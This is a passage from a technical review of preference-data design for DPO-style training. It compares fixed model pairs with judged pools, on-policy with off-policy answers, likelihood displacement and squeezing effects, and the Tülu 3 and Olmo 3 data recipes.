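The fixed pair lost its lead under IPO and SimPO. Melikidze's team attributes this to the pair's lack of diversity, which could make a student overspecialize under these losses. Under SimPO, however, the fixed pair gained slightly more than it had under DPO, and it fell behind only because the other rules improved so much. UltraFeedback's rule rose from 3.6 points to 18.1, mostly on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K and IFEval together, the fixed pair still had the largest gain of any rule under both IPO and SimPO.

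The training settings changed along with the loss. The DPO students trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, while the others trained for one, with a learning rate a quarter as high. A builder who compares pools under one loss and one set of settings could easily get a ranking that another setup would reverse.

### More answers or more prompts

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that with a limited budget for human labeling, collecting more answers to fewer prompts worked better than collecting fewer answers to more prompts.

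ActiveUltraFeedback provides a rough comparison for AI labels. DRTS draws on 300,000 answers, 30 for each of 10,000 prompts, while UltraFeedback's rule draws on 240,000, four for each of 60,000 prompts. The student trained on fewer prompts did better, which agrees with Song and colleagues, although the pairing rule differed as well as the allocation. More candidates help only if the rule uses them to widen the quality gap. The ten-model pool kept most of the benefit with a third of the answers.

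*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a different problem, in which the student samples answers during reinforcement learning. If every sample takes the same compute, its mathematical bound implies that new prompts are more useful than extra answers to old ones. In practice an extra answer takes less compute, because the model has already processed the prompt. The best number of answers per prompt then grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of the compute needed to process a prompt to the compute needed to generate an answer, so a ratio eight times as high calls for about four times as many answers. The bound concerns how accurately the samples represent the student's average reward and doesn't cover the choice of two contrasting answers for DPO.

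### Combining several narrow pairs

A builder without a judge might still want to use more than one fixed pair of models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tests two ways of combining pairs. One puts the data from all the pairs into a single training set. The other, Preference Delta Aggregation, trains the student separately on each pair's data and merges the results.

Each run trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The merging method breaks each adapter's change to the student into directions and their strengths. It rotates the directions to match those of one reference adapter as closely as possible, then averages the directions and strengths across the adapters. This produces a single adapter no larger than the originals.

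The student was Qwen3-8B. For reasoning, the adapters came from three pairs, such as DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B. For answering questions with a search tool, they came from four. All the generators were weaker than the student.

| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| One pair, average result | 75.1 | 52.4 |
| One pair, best result | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs in one training set | 74.9 | 52.8 |
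| One adapter per pair, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| One adapter per pair, aligned and averaged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Mixing the pairs in one training set did about as well as using an average pair and worse than using the best one. On the search task, joint training used the same data and almost the same number of steps as the separate runs combined, so a shortage of training doesn't explain the result. Every merging method in the paper beat the best single pair on search. On reasoning, a plain average fell slightly short of the best single pair, and two other methods barely passed it, scoring 77.5 and 77.7.

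The search adapters learned different behaviors. After training on one pair, Qwen3-8B adapted its searches in 89% of cases but verified information in only 5%. After training on another, it adapted its searches in 15% of cases and verified information in 76%. The merged model did both more than half the time. These results cover one set of training questions per task, and the paper offers no way to predict which adapters will combine well.

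Curci and colleagues had more success with mixing. Their unjudged set from nine generators beat the average fixed pair for three of four students, but it beat the student's best fixed pair in only two cases. Without a judge, adding generators seems to help more by avoiding a bad pair than by improving on a good one.

### Three studies of fixed pairs

Two of the three main studies of fixed pairs found that these pairs match or beat judged data under DPO, and the third found that they perform much worse. Melikidze's and Curci's teams even used the same pair of models.

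| | Geng and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main student | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | OLMo 2 1B, after SFT |
| Prompts | Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | OLMo 2 1B's preference data |
| Fixed pair | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B |
| Loss | DPO | DPO | DPO, adjusted for length |
| Gain from the fixed pair | +6.2 | +13.7 | +0.7 |
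| Gain from a judged pool | +5.8 | +3.6 to +11.1 | +4.8 |

For the second study, the judged range runs from UltraFeedback's rule to best against worst.

The studies disagree partly because Curci's team didn't use AlpacaEval 2, where the fixed pair gained 31.6 points in Melikidze's study. But the results also differ widely on the tests that both teams used. The same pair of models raised GSM8K scores by 5.5 points in one study and 1.2 in the other, and IFEval scores by 4.7 and 1.1.

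Sampling temperature is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Curci's team used 0.2 and Melikidze's used 1.0. But Geng and colleagues had their Llama models always choose the most likely next token, which makes a model's style even more regular than a temperature of 0.2 does. That fixed pair still raised the student's average by almost 4 points.

The length adjustment probably isn't decisive either. SimPO also adjusts for length, and the fixed pair still raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's GSM8K score by 6.3 points with it.

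Tuning is harder to rule out. Curci's team got its best results from fixed pairs at very low learning rates, often 10⁻⁷, while Melikidze's team used 2 × 10⁻⁵. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Melikidze's team trained only an adapter, which usually calls for a higher rate. An adapter may also limit how far a student can drift toward another model's habits. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* also trained only adapters on its single pairs, and every pair in its main results improved both of its students.

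The student model is the other strong candidate for the cause. When Melikidze's team switched to the Tülu 3 prompts, the fixed pair again beat the original dataset, by 12.4 points to 4.3, so the favorable result holds for this student on two sets of prompts. Geng and colleagues also succeeded with OLMo-2-7B-SFT on prompts from the OLMo 2 data, which makes the OLMo family an unlikely cause. A student with 1 billion parameters may have less skill for a contrast to bring out. But size can't fully explain the results, because three of Curci's students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and still gained little or got worse with a Qwen3 pair. Those three were finished chat models, which had less left to gain even from judged data.

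Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci's pairs, once with an adapter and once with all its weights, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the student model and how much from the tuning method.

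## How far the answers lie from the model being trained

The same answer can be likely under one student model and unlikely under another. The usual measure of an answer's distance from the student is the log-probability the student assigns to it before training, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a 200-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token under the student. The student gives each token a typical probability of 67%, and the total log-probability is −80. For a second answer of the same length that averages −1.2, the typical probability is 30% and the total is −240. The student is about 3 × 10⁶⁹ times as likely to generate the first answer as the second, though it will almost certainly never generate either one word for word.

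The total also depends on length. A 600-token answer at −0.4 per token comes to −240 too, even if it reads exactly like the student's own work. Averaging per token removes most of this effect, but an answer that keeps repeating a phrase gets a high average, because each repetition is easy to predict. Style can also dominate the average. If 180 of an answer's 200 tokens average −0.4 and the other 20 are emojis and headings that average −8.4, the whole answer averages −1.2, although its content may be just what the student would have written.

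Even the student's own answers have log-probabilities well below zero, so the distance of another model's answers is best measured against the student's on the same prompts. If the student's answers average −0.4 per token and GPT-4's average −1.2, GPT-4's are 0.8 per token further away. This difference doesn't show whether GPT-4's answers are better or worse.

### What happens when DPO pushes down an unlikely answer

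DPO trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that lowering the rejected answer's probability has odd side effects when the model was already unlikely to write that answer.

At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A training step of size η that makes word k less likely lowers its score by η(1 − π_k), where π_k is its probability before the step. It also raises the score of every other word i by ηπ_i, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. The table shows the result of one step with η = 1 for a choice among four words.

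| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of A, the most likely word, makes all the others more likely. When D is pushed down instead, it loses less than one percentage point, but A gains ten, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected word is less likely and when the student already strongly favors one word, as language models often do.

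The upward push on the chosen answer only partly offsets the effect. Both answers start from the same prompt, so at the first word the two pushes together change only the scores of the two answers' own first words. Once the answers diverge, the downward push acts alone at each point in the rejected answer. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so this push also changes what the student would write in similar places, including partway through the chosen answer. If another model wrote the chosen answer, many of its words are in the same position as B and C and lose probability to words the student already rates as most likely.

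To test this account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 5,000 from Anthropic's human-labeled chat data. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and of variants such as ChatGPT's rephrasings. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, but those of the rejected answers fell faster, so the loss still improved.

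The missing probability went to the words the student ranked highest at each point in the chosen answer. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, traces the squeezing to rejected answers that the student already separates easily from the chosen ones. The weight σ(−m) shrinks for these pairs, but often not enough to prevent harmful updates. Answers from a much weaker generator can therefore keep harming the student after it has learned what it can from them.

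To reduce the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before DPO by running SFT on both answers in each pair instead of only the chosen one. They then ran DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting student won 47% of comparisons against the ordinarily trained student before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 47% and 60%. The extra SFT also doubled the number of answers used to train the student before DPO, so reducing the squeezing effect may not account for the whole gain.

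### When the chosen answer loses probability too

Chosen answers can become less likely even when the student wrote both answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the training loss improves.

The DPO loss compares only the two answers in each pair, so any probability they lose can go to answers that nobody judged. For this reason, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the preference data covers the possible answers poorly. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is partly protected because the model being trained keeps writing new answers, which the reward model scores.

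Razin and colleagues demonstrated displacement with one-word answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. After brief SFT, the team ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the chosen word's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Student | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
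| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to another spelling of the chosen word, but harmful if it moves to a word with the opposite meaning. The harmful shift tended to happen when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

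The cause is how models represent words. Each word has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with another that represents the text so far. Training moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, as a simplification, that each word's vector is a single number for how affirmative it is, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so one unit of training changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. "No" rises by one point relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises by two points relative to "No".

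For whole answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺.

S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the vectors the student computes at each token of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score predicts more displacement. If S⁺ is (10, 0), a rejected answer with S⁻ at (2, 9) scores −80, and one more similar to the chosen answer, with S⁻ at (9, 3), scores −10. Doubling the length of the similar answer would move S⁻ to about (18, 6) and raise the score to 80, which makes long rejected answers especially risky.

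The team checked the measure by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers' log-probability rose for the lowest-scoring pairs and fell further as scores increased. Edit distance did not predict displacement, so Huang and Goyal's preference for pairs with a small edit distance doesn't necessarily conflict with this result.

Displacement made two models less safe in an experiment that trained them on their own answers. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the labels always favored the safer answer when the two differed in safety.

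Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Training on pairs with answers from many other models and human labels also prevented it, and caused no displacement. Wang and colleagues had found self-generated pairs the safest of several designs, but their pairs used the student's best and worst answers, which are less likely to be two similar refusals.

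Training on answers unlike the student's own and training on pairs of similar answers are therefore separate risks. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely when they trained Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm dataset. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely and only the rejected ones became less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the greater differences between UltraFeedback's answers, which come from models of unequal ability. Ren and Sutherland's small models also lost probability on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, which suggests that the dataset alone doesn't prevent this loss.

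### Whether distant answers produce no gradient

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, make the stronger claim that the gradient vanishes when the chosen answer is strictly off-policy, meaning that the reference model gives it almost no probability. They reason that log(π/π₀), and with it the implicit reward margin m, goes to infinity as π₀ approaches zero. The weight σ(−m) then falls to zero, and the student learns nothing from the pair.

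At the start of training, the student and the reference model are identical, so every pair has the same weight. A chosen answer with a log-probability of −240 has a log-ratio of −240 − (−240) = 0, the same as one with a log-probability of −80. Zhang and colleagues obtain an infinite ratio only by letting π₀ go to zero while holding π fixed, which can't happen while the two models are identical.

The weight shrinks later, as the student learns to separate the two answers. It may shrink sooner for distant answers, since an unlikely token produces a larger gradient than a likely one and an unfamiliar style is easy to detect. That would fit the rapid drop in training loss that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained the student to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own. If so, the gradient faded because the student had learned something, though perhaps only GPT-4o's style.

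The reference model also limits what DPO can achieve, because the ideal student's probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. With β at 0.1, an answer whose log-probability starts 160 below another's needs a reward 16 points higher to become equally likely. Learning an answer is impossible only if its starting probability is exactly zero, which a standard language model doesn't assign, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the limit when they call it mathematically impossible to learn answers that the reference model would never write. The student can also learn from an answer without becoming likely to repeat it in full.

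In their own method, a model that reads images writes both answers, one with a clearer view of the image and one with a degraded view. This method reduced invented details more than methods that rely on human feedback. That is evidence that their pairs work, despite the flaw in the argument about gradients.

### The early case for on-policy data

In 2024, several teams concluded that models learn best from their own answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that this holds mainly when good answers differ greatly from what the model already tends to write. They trained models to write answers of a particular length. When the reward favored very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, the model learned faster and better if answers were sampled often from its latest version. When the reward favored the dataset's average length, fresh answers made little difference.

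Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared training students on their own fresh answers with training them on a fixed dataset. They used the same loss, IPO, for both and tested summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena prompts. Students trained on fresh answers generally did better than fixed-data students that had moved equally far from the reference model, and they reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The gap was largest for summarization and helpfulness. The fixed-data students did worse even though the team had tried several training settings for them and only one for the fresh-data students.

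Tang and colleagues found that neither the fixed data's narrower coverage nor its lower quality convincingly explained the gap, and that larger students didn't close it. Students trained on fixed data were better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones but wrote worse answers. Curci and colleagues later saw the same pattern in students trained on fixed pairs. Fixed data that resembled the starting model's own answers did help. Tang and colleagues did not use the strongest models of the time, which limits how far the result extends.

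Two other methods from 2024 brought these ideas to UltraFeedback. For SimPO, the students wrote new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, so the pairs were on-policy when training began but became less so as the student changed. WPO, or weighted preference optimization, keeps other models' answers but gives more weight to pairs that the student is more likely to have written. Whole-answer probabilities would make poor weights, since in the earlier example the answer with a log-probability of −80 would count 3 × 10⁶⁹ times as much as the one at −240. Per-token averages give more usable values of 0.67 and 0.30. Reweighting can't supply answers that the pool lacks, and it can discount a better answer because the student was unlikely to write it.

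Later work supports the case for on-policy data in some settings. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, EuroLLM-9B beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. When it was trained on answers from another model, aya-3B, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality, but aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so weaker answers could be part of the reason.

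*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of DPO in which the current student writes every new batch of answers. This differs from having the student answer all the prompts once before training, so evidence for one procedure doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### One labeler for both kinds of data

A comparison between on-policy and off-policy pairs can mislead if a different judge labels each kind. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) labeled both with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their off-policy pairs were the answers in binarized UltraFeedback, relabeled. For the on-policy pairs, the current student generated two answers to each of the same prompts.

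The team trained each student with two rounds of DPO and tried all four sequences of data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a finished chat model, while the other four students had been through only SFT. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
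| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

In one round of training, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's. After a first round on UltraFeedback, however, a second round on Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. The other three students generally did better with UltraFeedback, but many of the differences could be noise at such low win rates.

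Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the student has learned little about the labeler's preferences and benefits most from varied answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write fairly good answers and benefits most from high-quality ones. By this account, Llama began in the fine-tuning stage, Zephyr entered it after training on UltraFeedback, and the three weakest students never reached it.

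To separate these qualities from authorship, the team trained Zephyr on a further set of off-policy pairs, with both answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these answers to UltraFeedback's chosen answers 58.8% of the time after length correction, but the two answers in each pair were more alike.

| Who wrote the answers | Zephyr's gain in round one | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
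|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's generators | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In round one, Llama's answers and Zephyr's own worked about equally well, so distance from the model being trained can't explain why both did worse than UltraFeedback. In round two, Zephyr's own answers did best after length correction, but the raw win rates were almost identical, at 36.9% for Zephyr's answers and 37.0% for Llama's. UltraFeedback's drop in usefulness is less surprising given that the second round reused pairs Zephyr had already trained on.

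Sun and colleagues measure variety as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Much of the benefit of variety could come from a wider quality gap between the answers. UltraFeedback's pairs usually come from two different generators, while two random answers from one model tend to be similar. Sun's team didn't try pairing the best and worst of several student answers, which might have made on-policy data more useful in round one.

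The team also proposed a test for choosing between the two sources. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares the student's two answers with the two in UltraFeedback. If the student's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should use on-policy pairs. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of training. It picked the better source in 14 of the 15 DPO comparisons across the five students, though in some the sources differed by a few tenths of a point.

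The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its answers won 58% of the comparisons under PairRM, but UltraFeedback then helped it more than its own answers did. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Zephyr's answers only 46% of the time, so the test's mistake came from PairRM, its labeler. The test compares the quality of the two sources' answers, which fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of the chosen answers. A model that can't yet match the pool has more to learn from the pool's answers than from its own.

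A different loss, SLiC-HF, gave broadly similar results with one serious failure. Llama reached 28.9% after training on UltraFeedback, then fell to 12.7% after training on its own answers, a sequence that had worked well with DPO.

These results needn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh answers most useful when the student had to change a lot. Their students sampled repeatedly during training and could move toward better answers in small steps. Sun's students each wrote one batch per round, and a weak student's batch may contain few good answers.

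### The value of a pair depends on the student

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that a preference pair that benefits one model may harm another. It measures a pair's value by its influence, an estimate of how giving the pair slightly more weight in training would change the model's loss on separate validation data. A truncated version of the measure corrects a tendency to rate some pairs too highly.

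Calculating influence for a large dataset takes a lot of compute, so the paper selects pairs with a combination of simpler scores that also depend on the student. Across several model families, students trained on the selected pairs did better with less data. A judge's score alone can't provide this student-specific information, because a pair's score is the same for every student.

This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that different models learn pairs in much the same order, because a pair can be equally hard for two models to learn even if learning it improves only one of them.

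### Editing the student's own answer

A builder can also have a stronger model revise the student's answer to improve it. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed this method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) and called it Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR.

If the stronger model only lightly revises the student's answer, most of the chosen answer is still in the student's words, so it lies closer to the student than an answer the stronger model wrote from scratch. It can also contain an improvement that the student would rarely have sampled. The original and the revision differ mostly by deliberate corrections, so the student has fewer chances to learn the stronger model's habits instead.

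D'Oosterlinck's team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR pairs and on three comparable datasets, and CLAIR produced the largest improvement. One of the other datasets paired a stronger model's answers with the student's. The rejected answers in that dataset and in CLAIR come from the same student, so the two differ mainly in how the chosen answers were made. Revising the student's answers worked better than replacing them with a stronger model's. The result covers only one student, a finished chat model of the kind that also learned well from its own answers in Sun's experiments.

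Light revisions produce pairs of similar answers, which can cause likelihood displacement. The same paper introduces a set of losses called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Unlike DPO, these losses control whether each answer's probability rises or falls. One version raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, for cases where the chosen answer is better than what the student usually writes. Another lowers both, but the rejected answer's more, for cases where the student already writes better than the chosen answer.

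APO consistently beat conventional losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Choosing between its versions requires knowing whether the chosen answers are better than the student's own, which is the same comparison used in Sun's test. The version that makes chosen answers more likely would be the natural one to try on pairs such as those where a Qwen 72B answer is chosen over a Qwen 32B answer. On those pairs, DPO made both good answers less likely and left the student worse.

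## Which generators open-model builders use, and what their tests showed

Developers of open models choose generators under limits that controlled studies can ignore, such as license terms, labeling costs and a shortage of models that show their reasoning. The table compares six documented recipes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built Zephyr and SmolLM3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, built Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and the Japanese project LLM-jp built LLM-jp-4.

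| Model | Generators | Judge | Pairing rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (2023) | UltraFeedback's 17 | GPT-4 | Best against a random other | About 64,000 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | 22 models, with the student added in some pairs | GPT-4o | Best against a random lower-scored answer | 271,409 |
| SmolLM3, reasoning mode (2025) | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | None | Larger model over smaller | Not given |
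| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | None | Larger model over smaller | 200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, plus a judged pool | GPT-4.1 for the pool | Larger over smaller, and best against worst | 259,922 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | The student | gpt-oss-120b | Best against worst | 154,561 |

### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

Zephyr was the first widely used model trained on binarized UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues reused the dataset's existing answers and GPT-4 scores, so they didn't have to buy labels. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. They picked the rejected answer at random instead of using the lowest-scoring one, but reported no test of that choice. Their experiments varied the training stages, for example by adding SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers. Zephyr did well on chat tests but was far behind commercial models in math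 and coding.

A year later, Ai2 updated the pipeline, as *Tulu 3* (2024) describes. The developers replaced UltraFeedback's older generators, drew four models for each prompt and had GPT-4o score the answers on the same four aspects. They picked the rejected answer at random from those with a lower mean score than the chosen one, so no pair was a tie. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o among the 22 generators, so GPT-4o scored some of its own answers.

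In 19,444 of the pairs, the student model generated one of the two answers. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer, so the student's answer could be either chosen or rejected. But in the designs that made Wang and colleagues' students least safe, the student generated every rejected answer.

Another 19,890 pairs needed no judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the easier prompt was used as the rejected answer to the original prompt. These pairs clearly raised IFEval scores. Similar sets aimed at math and coding improved neither skill, and the developers left them out.

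### What the Tülu 3 developers tested

The choice of judge made little difference. Five judges labeled the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the models trained on those labels had average scores ranging from 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B as judge) to 57.3 (GPT-4o). Using Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, as the judge gave a score within 0.1 points of GPT-4o's. The developers chose GPT-4o for its convenience, price and speed.

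Training settings mattered much more. On UltraFeedback, an early student started at 55.7 and fell to 55.2 with standard DPO. With a version of DPO that adjusts for length, it scored from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the learning rate, β and the number of epochs, so poor settings could easily hide the benefit of a better pool.

To test on-policy data, the developers built three datasets from the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote both answers in each pair. In the second, which the developers called strictly on-policy, the student wrote one answer in each pair and another model wrote the other. The third mixed the two kinds of pairs so that each model contributed equally. Including the student's answers raised the average compared with using only other models' answers. The test did not include pairs written entirely by the student.

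They also compared 100,000 prompts that the student had seen during SFT with 100,000 new ones from the same sources, and the new prompts did slightly better. But the final mixture, which already included reused prompts, averaged 62.27 with seen prompts added from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 61.55 when unseen WildChat prompts were added as well. The final data for the 8-billion-parameter model left out those unseen prompts, while the 70-billion-parameter model's data included them.

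When the developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining its four answers per prompt, average performance stayed about the same. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' case for collecting more answers per prompt, because the expansion added no new answers.

Regenerating the answers and labels for three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, improved the students. The test changed the generators and the judge together, but the small differences between judges suggest that most of the improvement came from the newer answers. The full Tülu 3 mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter student and 3.3 for the 70-billion one. The developers suspect that most of UltraFeedback's generators were too weak for the larger student, though the mixture also had several times as many pairs.

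The developers checked more than 66,000 judged pairs whose prompts contained constraints that a program could verify. Only about 26,000 of the answers the judge chose met those constraints. Training on just the pairs that passed raised the IFEval score by one point but slightly lowered the overall average, so the developers kept the unverified pairs. A chosen answer can evidently be useful for training without being correct, as long as the rejected one is worse.

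Ai2 used nearly the same recipe for OLMo 2. The pool listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) combines strong generators such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B with much weaker ones, including Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. It also includes answers from the student's own SFT checkpoints.

### When the pool became too strong

For Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that answers without a long reasoning trace, the developers replaced most of the old generators with newer ones and replaced the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1. The table shows the scores that *Olmo 3* (2025) reports for a 7-billion-parameter student in development with each kind of data. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the average covers nine tests.

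| Preference data | Average | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
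| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 pair and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The newer generators and judge did not improve the average score over the OLMo 2 data. The developers concluded that most of the new generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. The student did gain 12.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 compared with the OLMo 2 data, but it lost 4.4 on BBH and 3.7 on IFEval. Pan and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answers helped mainly on AlpacaEval 2.

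The developers then widened the quality gap by making the rejected answers worse. Including answers from weaker models in every set that GPT-4.1 scored added 0.9 points, and rejecting the lowest-scoring answer instead of a random one added another 1.1. In this setting, adding weak generators to the pool helped more than replacing old ones with strong ones.

### What judged pairs and size-based pairs each added

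Data from the fixed pair of Qwen3 models needed no judge and matched the improved judged data on average, but the two datasets helped with different skills. The student scored 6.5 points higher on MATH and 2.9 higher on a programming test with the Qwen3 data. With the judged data, it scored 4.1 points higher on BBH and 3.7 higher on IFEval, where the Qwen3 data left it below its starting score.

Curci and colleagues saw a similar contrast in instruction following with a smaller student, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. OLMo 2's judged data raised its IFEval score by 9.2 points, and the same Qwen3 pair raised it by 0.4. An UltraFeedback-style judge scores instruction following directly, which a rule based on model size doesn't measure. But fixed pairs did raise IFEval scores for Tülu-3-8B-SFT in two other studies. That student started at about 71 in Geng and colleagues' tests, compared with 83.2 for the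 Olmo 3 student, so it had more room to improve.

Combining the two sources raised the average to 60.4, 2.8 points above the Qwen3 pair alone. About 70% of that lead comes from BBH, where the student scored 66.9 with both sources but no higher than 54 with either one alone. On the other eight tests, the lead averages 1.0 point. The two kinds of data may teach complementary skills, or combining them may have fixed something narrower, such as how the student states its final answer.

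The final dataset also has 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations that differ only in the last reply. The developers extended existing prompts with machine-written turns, then generated each pair's last replies with either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen3 models. They always labeled the stronger model's reply as preferred.

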